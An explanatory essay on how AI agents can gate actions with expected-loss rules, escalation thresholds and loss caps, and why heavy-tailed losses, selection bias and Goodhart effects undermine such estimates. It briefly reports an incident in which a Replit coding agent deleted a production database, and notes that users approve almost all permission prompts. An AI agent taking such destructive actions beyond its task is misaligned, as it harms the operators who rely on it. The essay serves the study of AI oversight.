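# AI agents that act on dollar estimates of risk when losses are heavy-tailed

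## The expected-loss rule and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a system that takes actions with outside effects, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or emailing a customer, without a person approving each step. Someone has to settle which of those actions may go ahead. One popular answer comes from insurance and cost-benefit analysis. Put a dollar figure on what the action is worth, put another on what it will cost on average if things go wrong, and act only when the benefit is larger. This is the expected-loss rule:

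benefit > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Each p is the probability of one possible harm, and each L is its size in dollars. The sum on the right is the expected loss. A gate is software that applies a rule like this to a proposed action and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. Escalation means passing the decision to a person or a more reliable system, at a cost.

For ordinary losses the rule is hard to fault. The trouble starts when a few rare losses make up most of the sum.

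### One action, worked through

Suppose an agent proposes to merge duplicate records in a company's customer database. (The figures are invented.) The merge saves $40 of clerical time. It has a 2% chance of combining the records of two different customers, which would cost $300 to untangle. It also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of wiping the live table when the backups don't work, which would cost $2 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $300 plus 0.00001 × $2,000,000, or $6 + $20 = $26. That is less than $40, so the agent goes ahead.

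About three quarters of the $26 comes from the risk of a wipe, which the company has probably never seen. If the true chance of a wipe is 1 in 40,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $56 and the agent should have stopped. An engineer can check the 2% figure by looking through a few hundred past merges, but can't tell which of those two chances is right that way.

### When to act and when to escalate

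Most agents have a third option besides acting and doing nothing, which is to ask. Take an agent that is about to issue a refund and believes, with probability p, that the refund is correct. Sending the case to a clerk costs e. A wrong refund costs w, which is more than e. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, an experimental study of how language models make this choice, derive the best policy in two lines. Escalating costs e for certain. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and w if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p)w. Acting is at least as cheap when

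(1 − p)w ≤ e, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − e/w.

This is the expected-loss rule with a single harm and the clerk's saved time as the benefit. If the clerk costs $4 and a wrong refund costs $15, the threshold is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73, so the agent can be wrong a little more than one time in four and still save money. If the mistake costs $2,000, perhaps because the refund covers a business customer's whole account, the threshold rises to 0.998, which allows one error in 500.

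The formula is much older than language models. Chow's rule, from 1970, covers classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that such a classifier should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c, where c is the loss from declining as a fraction of the loss from an error. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so with c at 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same choice. This tolerance for rough estimates is useful at low stakes but mostly disappears at high ones. An agent with a threshold of 0.998 has to distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand from one of three in a thousand.

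The derivation assumes calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that any constant bias in p, upward or downward, raises expected cost. The size of the increase depends on w. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by one percentage point will act in some cases where asking was cheaper, and it loses up to 0.01 × w each time. That is 15 cents when w is $15, but $20, or five times the price of asking, when w is $2,000.

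The derivation also assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a junior agent that can hand its work to a senior one. If the senior agent is right with probability q, the threshold at the junior agent's last step becomes q − e/w. At earlier steps, the threshold has another term for the computing cost the junior agent would still incur to finish. Help is worth less when the reviewer can be wrong, so a reviewer who is right 95% of the time lowers the $2,000 threshold from 0.998 to 0.948.

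### Why people want a dollar rule

One alternative is to have a person approve every action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval at run time, and that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. People stop reading the prompts when there are so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one plainly dangerous command among routine ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automated check at the time, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact percentages may not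 apply to a careful engineer, but they give little support for adding more prompts. Review also takes up labour that the agent was supposed to save. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes that people review an action only when the loss avoided exceeds the cost of review.

Fixed permissions take less work, but they don't account for how much an action could lose. An agent with permission to issue refunds can issue one for $5 or $50,000 unless someone has set a limit. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database. Investigators traced the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

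An auditor can also inspect a dollar estimate by asking where the 2% came from, who chose $300, and how the verdict would change if either were wrong. Xu and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their method, which computes losses from documented rules instead of asking a language model to judge them. Seeing the assumptions doesn't tell the auditor whether they are sound, and for the 1-in-100,000 event that may be impossible to determine.

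Courts have reasoned in this way for decades. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker, sprang a leak and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose, and nearby tugs could have kept her afloat if anyone had been aboard to raise the alarm. To decide whether her owner was partly to blame, Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, proposed that an owner is at fault if B < PL, where B is the burden of adequate precautions, P is the probability that a barge breaks away, and L is the gravity of the resulting injury. If B is instead the cost of asking a clerk, the same inequality is the condition for escalating a refund.

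Hand put no numbers into the formula. He pointed to the crowded harbour, the short January days and the wartime traffic, and held that the barge should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, doubt that Hand's version of the formula always leads to efficient care, though they note that scholars of law and economics treat the opinion as the first cost-benefit test of negligence. In one of their examples, an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $1,000, an expected loss of $100. The injurer could remove the risk for $60, and the victim could halve it for $40. If the victim has already spent the $40, the injurer's $60 would prevent only $50 of expected loss and is not worth spending. The same reasoning applies to gates, so a $4 review of a refund is worth doing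 only if it prevents more than $4 of the expected loss that remains after backups, spending limits and every other check.

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) criticizes existing controls for treating refunds and database changes as a yes-or-no permission problem, and proposes to price each action before it runs. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) defines the price as the risk of carrying out the action minus the risk of a fixed safe substitute, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed deletion instead of making it. A gate allows the action only if a cautious estimate of the price fits within the remaining budget, and then deducts that estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, runs the substitute or asks a person. This test is similar to the expected-loss rule but does not consider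 the action's benefit.

Engineers also combine prices with outright prohibitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating if confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds a spending limit. Only the confidence test uses a probability. Hootleash's *Put a price tag on every autonomous action* advertises a pre-launch product with a value-at-risk figure for every decision, stop-loss limits in dollars and "auditor-grade documentation".

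### The vocabulary of losses

Much of the vocabulary comes from banking and insurance. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets capital standards for international banks, officially defines three of the terms below. Its *Definitions and application* defines operational risk, and its *Market risk terminology* defines value at risk and expected shortfall. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
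|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often losses occur | An agent issues 30 wrong refunds a month |
| Severity | How large each loss is | A typical wrong refund costs $15 |
| Heavy tail | A loss distribution in which very large losses are common enough to dominate the total | One wiped database costs more than ten years of wrong refunds |
| Tail index (α) | A number for how fast large losses become rarer; lower is heavier | At α = 1, losses above $2 million are half as common as losses above $1 million; at α = 2, a quarter as common |
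| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss exceeded with only a stated small probability in a stated period | With a monthly 99% VaR of $50,000, losses pass $50,000 in one month out of a hundred |
| Expected shortfall (CVaR) | The average loss in the worst stated share of cases | In the worst 1% of months, losses average $600,000 |
| Operational risk | The risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, including legal risk | An agent emails one customer's records to another, and a regulator fines the company |

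Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the Pareto distribution as the standard model of heavy-tailed losses. If θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (θ/x)^α. The mean is αθ/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or below. With θ at $1,000, the figures for a single loss are as follows.

| α | Mean loss | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall | Share of the mean from losses above $1 million |
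|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | about $21,500 | about $65,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | about $66,000 | about $724,000 | 50% |
| 1 | infinite | $100,000 | infinite | undefined |

At α = 1.1, only about one loss in 2,000 exceeds $1 million, yet those losses make up half of the mean. VaR is finite for every α in the table, so a gate that uses VaR will produce a plausible-looking number even where there is no finite average loss.

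When a loss is thin-tailed, no single case dominates the total. One example is the staff time spent correcting an agent's small mistakes. Most corrections take five or ten minutes and even a bad one takes only an hour, so a high monthly total means there were many corrections. Damage to a database is heavy-tailed. Usually someone restores a backup within hours, but in rare cases the backup is gone too, and the loss from one such case exceeds all the others combined.

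Taleb draws the same contrast with height and wealth in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it.

### What the rule takes for granted

The refund calculation treated w, the size of the error, as a known, fixed sum, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list among the limits of their model. When the size of the error varies, its mean replaces w, and the rule then depends on five assumptions.

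1. The mean exists. If it is infinite, the threshold 1 − e/w goes to 1, and the agent must escalate every action that carries any chance of such a loss. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of α below 1 for cyber losses and for several lines of bank operational loss. They accept that the world holds a finite amount of money, but warn that simply putting a bound on the model can give varying or misleading answers. Some pricing formulas need more than a mean. The reference formula in Chen's *Foundations* averages an exponential of the loss, and for a Pareto loss without a cap that average is infinite at every α.

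2. Someone can estimate the mean. In the Pareto example, moving α from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the mean from $11,000 to $21,000 and so cuts the permitted error rate almost in half. Few loss records could tell those two values apart.

3. Choosing actions by their estimates does not bias the estimates. A gate passes the actions that look cheap, and some of them look cheap only because the estimate is too low.

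4. Losses can be added up over many actions. An average is a good guide for an operator who takes the same gamble thousands of times and can pay for the bad draws. Taleb makes the point about insurance, which depends on losses coming from many events and not from one.

5. Dollars capture the harm. The Basel Committee leaves reputational and strategic risk out of its definition of operational risk, so even a bank that measures by the official definition is not counting everything it stands to lose. Harm to people outside the company enters the sum only if somebody gives it a price.

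## Why the mean of a heavy-tailed loss is hard to estimate

The expected-loss rule needs an average loss, and when losses are heavy-tailed, that average depends mostly on events that nobody has recorded yet. For a Pareto distribution, we can calculate how much it depends on them using the mean given earlier, αθ/(α − 1), where θ is the smallest possible loss and the tail index α is above 1.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent can take an action worth $10 that goes wrong one time in 1,000. When it goes wrong, the loss follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000. The expected loss from acting is a thousandth of that distribution's mean, so the agent should act if the mean is below $10,000.

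| α | Mean loss | Expected loss per action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $4,333 | $4.33 | act |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | $11.00 | refuse |
| 1.05 | $21,000 | $21.00 | refuse |
| 1 or below | infinite | infinite | refuse, whatever the benefit |

The verdict flips at an α of about 1.11.

### What a hundred losses can settle

Suppose the company has records of 100 such losses, which takes about 100,000 actions at this failure rate. If the losses follow an exact Pareto distribution, the best estimate of α is the number of losses, n, divided by the sum of ln(x/θ) over all of them. Its standard error is about α/√n, which is 0.11 when α is 1.1 and n is 100.

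A range of two standard errors around the estimate puts the tail index between 0.88 and 1.32. At 1.32 the mean is about $4,100 and the agent should act, but at 0.88 the mean is infinite. The company would need about 1,900 losses, or nearly two million actions, to separate 1.1 from 1.05 by two standard errors.

This is the favourable case, because it assumes that one power law covers every loss from $1,000 up. Real losses often follow a power law only above some threshold, so statisticians estimate α from the largest ones. Chen and Wang describe the usual method, the Hill estimator, and suggest, as a rough guide, using the top 1% to 5% of the data. With 100 losses, that is five at most, and the standard error of the estimate grows to about 0.5. The method can work well with more data. The estimates settle near 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, which implies an infinite mean,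 but they never settle for AT&T's stock data.

### Why the average usually comes out low

Averaging the 100 losses is simpler than estimating α, but when α is 1.1, the average will usually be too low. The largest 1% of losses account for about 66% of the mean, and the largest 0.01%, each above $4.3 million, account for about 43%. A record of 100 losses has a 99% chance of containing none from that largest 0.01%.

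In the 99% of records without a huge loss, the average loss is about $6,200. From such a record, the company would estimate the action's expected loss at $6.20, when the true figure is $11, and let the agent go ahead. In the other 1%, a single huge loss adds at least $43,000 to the average, which makes the estimate at least four times the true figure.

The sample mean is unbiased because, across many companies, a few enormous overestimates offset the many underestimates. But a company has only its own record, and the average of that record is probably below the true mean. In simulations from *What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020), which used samples of 1,000 observations with α = 1.25, the sample mean fell below the true mean about 80% of the time.

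Taleb also derives how much of the mean comes from losses larger than the largest one in the sample. On average the share is

Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1),

where n is the number of losses and Γ is the gamma function, which is close to 1 for the values here. After 100 losses the hidden share is 31% at an α of 1.3 and 63% at 1.1. After 10,000 losses it is still 41% at 1.1. For a normal distribution the hidden part shrinks so quickly that ordinary sampling error swamps it.

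Individual losses also make the risk look smaller than it is, because most of them are below the mean. At an α of 1.1, about 93% are. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) describes the same effect when rare large losses pull down the average of otherwise good results. With α at 1.15, more than 90% of the results are better than the true average.

A safety margin would help if we knew how large to make it, but the size needed depends heavily on α. A typical record with no huge loss in it needs about $4,800 added to its average if α is 1.1, and about $13,500 if α is 1.05. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) proves a related result for quantities that are risky to overestimate, such as a payoff. Subtracting a fixed margin from the sample mean cannot make overestimates as rare as desired, because a single outlier can outweigh the margin. A margin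 that grows fast enough to offset such outliers makes the estimate useless. Better estimators exist, but they don't simply shift the sample mean by a set amount.

### How much data would be enough

With thin tails, the error in an average of n losses shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. For a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2, the error eventually shrinks like n^(1/α − 1), so halving it takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times the data. That is about 20 times the data when α is 1.3, about 2,000 times when it is 1.1, and about two million times when it is 1.05.

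*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) defines a measure, κ, of how slowly a sample average stabilizes as observations are added. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 1 for a distribution whose average never becomes more stable. An average from a heavier-tailed distribution needs roughly n^(1/(1 − κ)) observations to be as reliable as an average of n normal observations. Even a Pareto distribution with an α of 3, which has a finite variance, needs 543 observations to match 30 normal ones.

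For the "80/20" Pareto distribution, in which a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total, α is about 1.14. Taleb's paper puts the number of observations needed to estimate the mean at more than a billion, while *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts it at 100 billion. Both figures are more losses than any company will record. They differ so much because κ is in an exponent, and moving it from 0.84 to 0.87 multiplies the answer by more than 100.

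The book recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it, which uses the shape of the whole sample and works better than averaging. The advice is sound, but it doesn't make the decision about the $10 action reliable, because that decision depends on whether α is above or below 1.11. The method also relies on extrapolation. The largest of 100 losses is typically around $90,000, so the company would be assuming that the pattern up to that amount continues into the millions.

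### The dismal theorem

Averaging over the possible values of α to account for uncertainty about it can make matters worse. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed this in a result called the dismal theorem, which has five premises.

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

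2. Future growth in consumption is uncertain, and so is its spread, s. For any given s the distribution can be thin-tailed, for example normal.

3. People learn about s from a finite number of observations, n. They start from a prior proportional to s^(−k), which makes large values of s unlikely but rules none of them out.

4. A forecast has to average over every s that remains possible. Averaging normal distributions with different spreads gives a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls only as a power, with an exponent of n + k. More data makes the tail thinner, but it remains a power law.

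5. Nobody knows enough in advance to put a firm limit on the damage.

The chance of a disaster then falls as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption during the disaster rises exponentially. The value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite.

Weitzman keeps the figure finite by putting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. It is about 1% of today's consumption if that value is 100 times consumption per head, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. Weitzman's theorem is that as this value grows without limit, so does the expected value of the guaranteed unit, for any n and any k.

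When losses are measured in dollars, the problem arises without any assumption about how people value consumption. If 100 losses give an estimate for α of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.11, there is roughly an 18% chance that α is 1 or lower. The mean is infinite in those cases, so the average over all cases is infinite too. The average remains infinite even if α is assumed to be above 1, as long as values right down to 1 are possible, because α/(α − 1) rises so steeply near 1. An agent that followed the rule strictly would refuse the action however large the benefit.

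Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive for a wide range of cases. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) challenged the first premise with an example. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid. A society that fitted the premise would pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive, so the harm must be very large but finite.

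Nordhaus also disputed the fifth premise. He used Antarctic ice cores to set an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and a finite upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity. He then measured how heavy the tail of economic disasters was across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was about 4.2 for falls in output of more than about 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, although many of the most extreme observations came from Liberia alone. With an index of 3, the theorem would hold only if people were about twice as risk-averse as Weitzman assumed. These data are decent evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about Weitzman's subject, which was warming beyond anything in the record.

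Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine estimates of a tail. Weitzman had averaged the upper 5% points of 22 climate studies, and Nordhaus objected that independent studies should be pooled. In his example, one sample has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their upper limits for the mean gives 0.36, while pooling the data gives 0.02. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, granted the principle but replied that most climate scientists see the studies as rival models, which can't be pooled as if they were samples from one source. A company with three loss models from three vendors would have to decide whether to treat them as independent samples or rival models before combining them.

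On the main issue, Weitzman answered that his argument did not depend on the infinity. Even with a limit on temperature, the limit on lost welfare would be something like the value of civilization, and the cost-benefit result would depend on that very large and very uncertain number. Weitzman (2011), writing in a symposium with Nordhaus and the economist Robert Pindyck, again emphasized the basic ideas more than the mathematics.

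Nordhaus's asteroid example makes the literal infinity hard to defend. Weitzman's complaint about sensitivity still holds, and it is the one that matters for software that has to produce a number. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no decision, and that a disaster no available choice could prevent does not affect the comparison between choices. An agent merging customer records therefore needs to count only the losses that the merge makes more likely.

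### When the argument behind a probability is wrong

In the running example, failures happen one time in 1,000, which is often enough to count them. For much rarer failures, someone has to calculate the probability from an argument. For example, if one backup fails one time in 100 and another one time in 1,000, both should fail together one time in 100,000.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the probability of the harm if the argument is sound. Writing X for the harm and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

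P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

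The same thing can happen with the database merge described earlier, which saved $40 against an expected loss of $26. Suppose the engineers estimated a 1-in-100,000 chance of a wipe by assuming that their safeguards fail independently. Suppose also that this assumption has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, perhaps because one password opens both the live table and the backups, and that a wipe has a 1% chance of happening if it is wrong. The probability of a wipe then roughly doubles, the expected loss rises to about $46, and the agent should no longer go ahead with the merge.

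One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance that a risk argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw had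 not hidden a large risk.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to law. It discusses a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10^40. That estimate can hardly reassure a court, because an error in the reasoning behind it is much more likely than that.

If an estimate of 30% is wrong, the true probability could just as easily be lower as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Independent arguments for the same conclusion shrink the risk, since all of them would have to fail. Ord and colleagues give this reply to the objection that every argument might be flawed, so nothing would ever be safe enough. They also accept that some tiny probabilities are reliable, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery.

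The formula's main weakness is P(X | not A), the chance of harm if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. In the database example, changing it from 1% to 0.1% brings the expected loss back to about $28, and the merge goes ahead. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate is falsely precise than for producing a better one.

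### Capping the loss

Nordhaus describes a way to check how much a decision depends on extreme events. A planner decides how far buildings must stand from a fault line, first ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then ignoring only those rarer than once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, the decision hardly depends on the tail.

The $10 action does badly on this test. At an α of 1.1, if every loss above $1 million counts as $1 million, the mean is about $6,000 and the agent should act. Raising the limit to $50 million raises the mean to about $7,600. The mean reaches $10,000 only when the limit is $10 trillion, so an agent that sets no limit refuses the action because of losses larger than any company could suffer.

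Some limit is therefore realistic. For a smallest loss θ and a limit c, the mean is

θ + θ × (1 − (θ/c)^(α − 1)) / (α − 1),

which is finite for every α. (At an α of exactly 1 it becomes θ + θ ln(c/θ).) Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, describe this treatment as an absorbing barrier. They prefer a smoother method that avoids a sudden break at the limit, but the barrier fits an account that simply runs out of money.

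| α | Mean with no cap | Cap of $50 million | Cap of $1 million | Cap of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $4,333 | $4,200 | $3,910 | $3,500 |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | $7,610 | $5,990 | $4,690 |
| 0.9 | infinite | $20,500 | $10,950 | $6,850 |

The bottom row is plausible, since published estimates of α for bank and cyber losses include values below 1. With losses capped at $100,000, the action's expected loss is between $3.50 and $6.85, so the agent can act without anyone knowing α. The cap also makes the plain average usable. At an α of 1.1, the average of 100 capped losses has a standard error of about $1,080, which is small compared with the gap between the average and $10,000.

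A distant cap does much less to narrow the range of possible means. A company worth $50 million can't itself lose more than that, and Taleb and Cirillo give a firm's capitalization as a natural bound on its operational losses. But with a cap of $50 million, the mean still varies almost fivefold between the top and bottom rows. Weitzman's warning about arbitrary limits applies in full here, because the analyst has replaced an infinite figure with one that depends on where the limit falls.

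Weitzman allowed one exception, when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. He noted that a risk confined to one small part of someone's assets is limited in this way. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* similarly advises against taking risks without a reliable estimate, unless the maximum loss is bounded.

A cap limits losses only if something enforces it. An agent that pays from a prepaid account holding $100,000, with no overdraft and no way to top it up, can't pay out more than that. A spending limit doesn't guarantee this if the agent has permission to change it. A contract that limits a supplier's liability to $100,000 doesn't cap the total loss either, because the customer bears the rest.

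The cap also has to cover every way the agent can cause a loss. The prepaid account limits what the agent can spend, but it doesn't limit the loss if the agent can also email out customer records. The cap also has to apply to the total loss across all agents. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of reinsurance contracts, which almost always have a maximum claim, but a reinsurer can hold many contracts on the same source of risk. Similarly, forty agents with $100,000 each and the same faulty instruction can lose $4 million.

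Caps can fail too, and Ord and colleagues' formula gives the effect on the mean. Suppose a $100,000 cap fails 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the size of the loss, leaving the company's $50 million as the only limit. At an α of 0.9, the mean rises from $6,850 to about $6,990, and the agent can still act. If the fault that causes the largest losses also disables the cap, as a stolen administrator password might, the company should use the $50 million column.

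## Selection, repetition and shared errors

The calculations so far have taken one action at a time. In practice an agent may draft several plans and keep the one that looks cheapest, repeat similar actions thousands of times, and run alongside copies of itself that make the same mistakes. Any of these can turn a tolerable error in one estimate into a large loss. (The dollar examples below are invented.)

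### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent drafts ten plans for moving a customer database to a new server, each with a true expected loss of $100. The agent's estimates of these losses are unbiased, with normal errors and a standard deviation of $50, and it picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten such estimates averages about $23, but the chosen plan still has an expected loss of $100.

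Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the best-looking option leads to disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased, because the choice favours options with lucky errors. The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by the blogger lukeprog, quotes textbook figures for equally good options, where the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with thirty. With thirty database plans, the winning estimate would therefore fall to roughly zero.

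When the options differ in true value, the best one is chosen more often and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than people first thought. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the original paper's simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from the 0.22 first reported.

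A gate has the same bias, even though it doesn't rank actions. Suppose actions with a true expected loss of $100 and a benefit of $60 arrive one by one, and the gate admits those with an estimated loss below $60. With the same errors as before, it admits about 21% of them. Their estimated losses average about $32, so they seem to earn an average of $28 each, when each actually loses an expected $40. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this as the most general form of the problem, since it needs only a threshold and an uncertain estimate. Every admitted action would look worthwhile in the gate's log, because its estimated loss was below its benefit.

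### Heavy-tailed errors

Going from 10 options to 1,000 roughly doubles the typical error in the winning estimate if the errors are normally distributed, but increases it about tenfold if they follow a power law with a tail index of 2.

An estimate of a loss can't go below zero, so the worst underestimates occur when an action's true expected loss is enormous and its estimate is ordinary. Suppose 10,000 actions pass a gate with a $50 limit, and one of them, estimated at $5, has a true expected loss of $1 million. That action adds $100 to the average loss per admitted action, twice the gate's limit. If the operator tightens the limit to $10, the gate still admits the bad action. If it also rejects half of the sound ones, the bad action adds $200 per admitted action.

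Averages of past losses have the same problem. They were unbiased in the earlier Pareto example because a few huge overestimates offset the more common underestimates, and a gate rejects those overestimates.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the general case of a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options fades to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, that correlation turns negative, so stricter selection gives worse results. As a rough guide, a measure with an overall correlation of 0.9 can backfire once someone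 selects fewer than the top 49% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with heavy-tailed errors, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises without limit. An extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error, and bad options are as likely to have one as good options are. With sufficiently light-tailed errors and no ceiling on true value, raising the threshold keeps increasing the average true value of the accepted options.

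These results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues accept seems to be false in practice. Dependence can make the outcome worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero at every level of the true value, yet stricter selection drives the true value towards minus infinity.

Not every estimator has heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. But those models score text, and the finding may not carry over to an estimator of dollar losses, which has to cover both a $15 refund and a $2 million data wipe.

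### What shrinkage repairs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before making the estimate. If true values and errors are both normal, the corrected figure is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the estimate is

1 / (1 + (σₑ/σₜ)²),

where σₑ is the spread of the errors and σₜ is the spread of the true values.

Suppose plans of a certain kind have true expected losses averaging $100, with a spread of $25. An estimator with typical errors of $50 gets a weight of 0.2, so its $23 estimate for one plan becomes 0.2 × $23 + 0.8 × $100, or about $85. A more careful estimator, with typical errors of $10, gets a weight of 0.86, so its $50 estimate for a second plan becomes about $57. The second plan has the higher raw estimate but is the better choice after the adjustment. If the job is worth only $60, no estimate from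 the noisier estimator can justify a plan, because the raw figure would have to be below minus $100.

If every estimate has the same prior and the same reliability, shrinkage corrects the forecasts without changing the ranking. When reliability varies, it can also change the choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of which had estimation errors four times as wide as the others'. The two groups were equally good on average, but the charity with the highest estimate came from the more uncertain group 93% of the time. Ignoring that group saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate, and shrinkage did better than either policy.

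Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. But a company like Meta can compare one experiment with many similar ones. An operator correcting an estimate for a 1-in-100,000 database wipe has no such collection, and has to guess both the spread of true values and the spread of estimation errors. titotal raises this problem for charities, and adds that long-tailed errors make the winner's curse larger than the normal model implies.

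Shrinkage is also only as good as its prior. If the prior leaves out the possibility of losing the backups, averaging with it will not add that possibility. So shrinkage should work well for wrong refunds and much less well for the rare events that dominate a heavy-tailed sum.

### Actions that pass one by one and ruin their owner

Even perfect estimates don't make the rule safe to apply repeatedly. An action that gains $150 but has a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $100, so the rule allows it with a $50 margin.

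A firm with $2 million of capital can't survive that loss until it has earned another $8 million, which takes about 53,300 actions. The chance of at least one loss in that many independent actions is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^53,300 ≈ 41%.

At 1,000 actions a day, the firm would run this risk in under two months. Its expected profit of about $2.7 million over the same actions is correct, but it averages a 59% chance of having $10 million with a 41% chance of bankruptcy.

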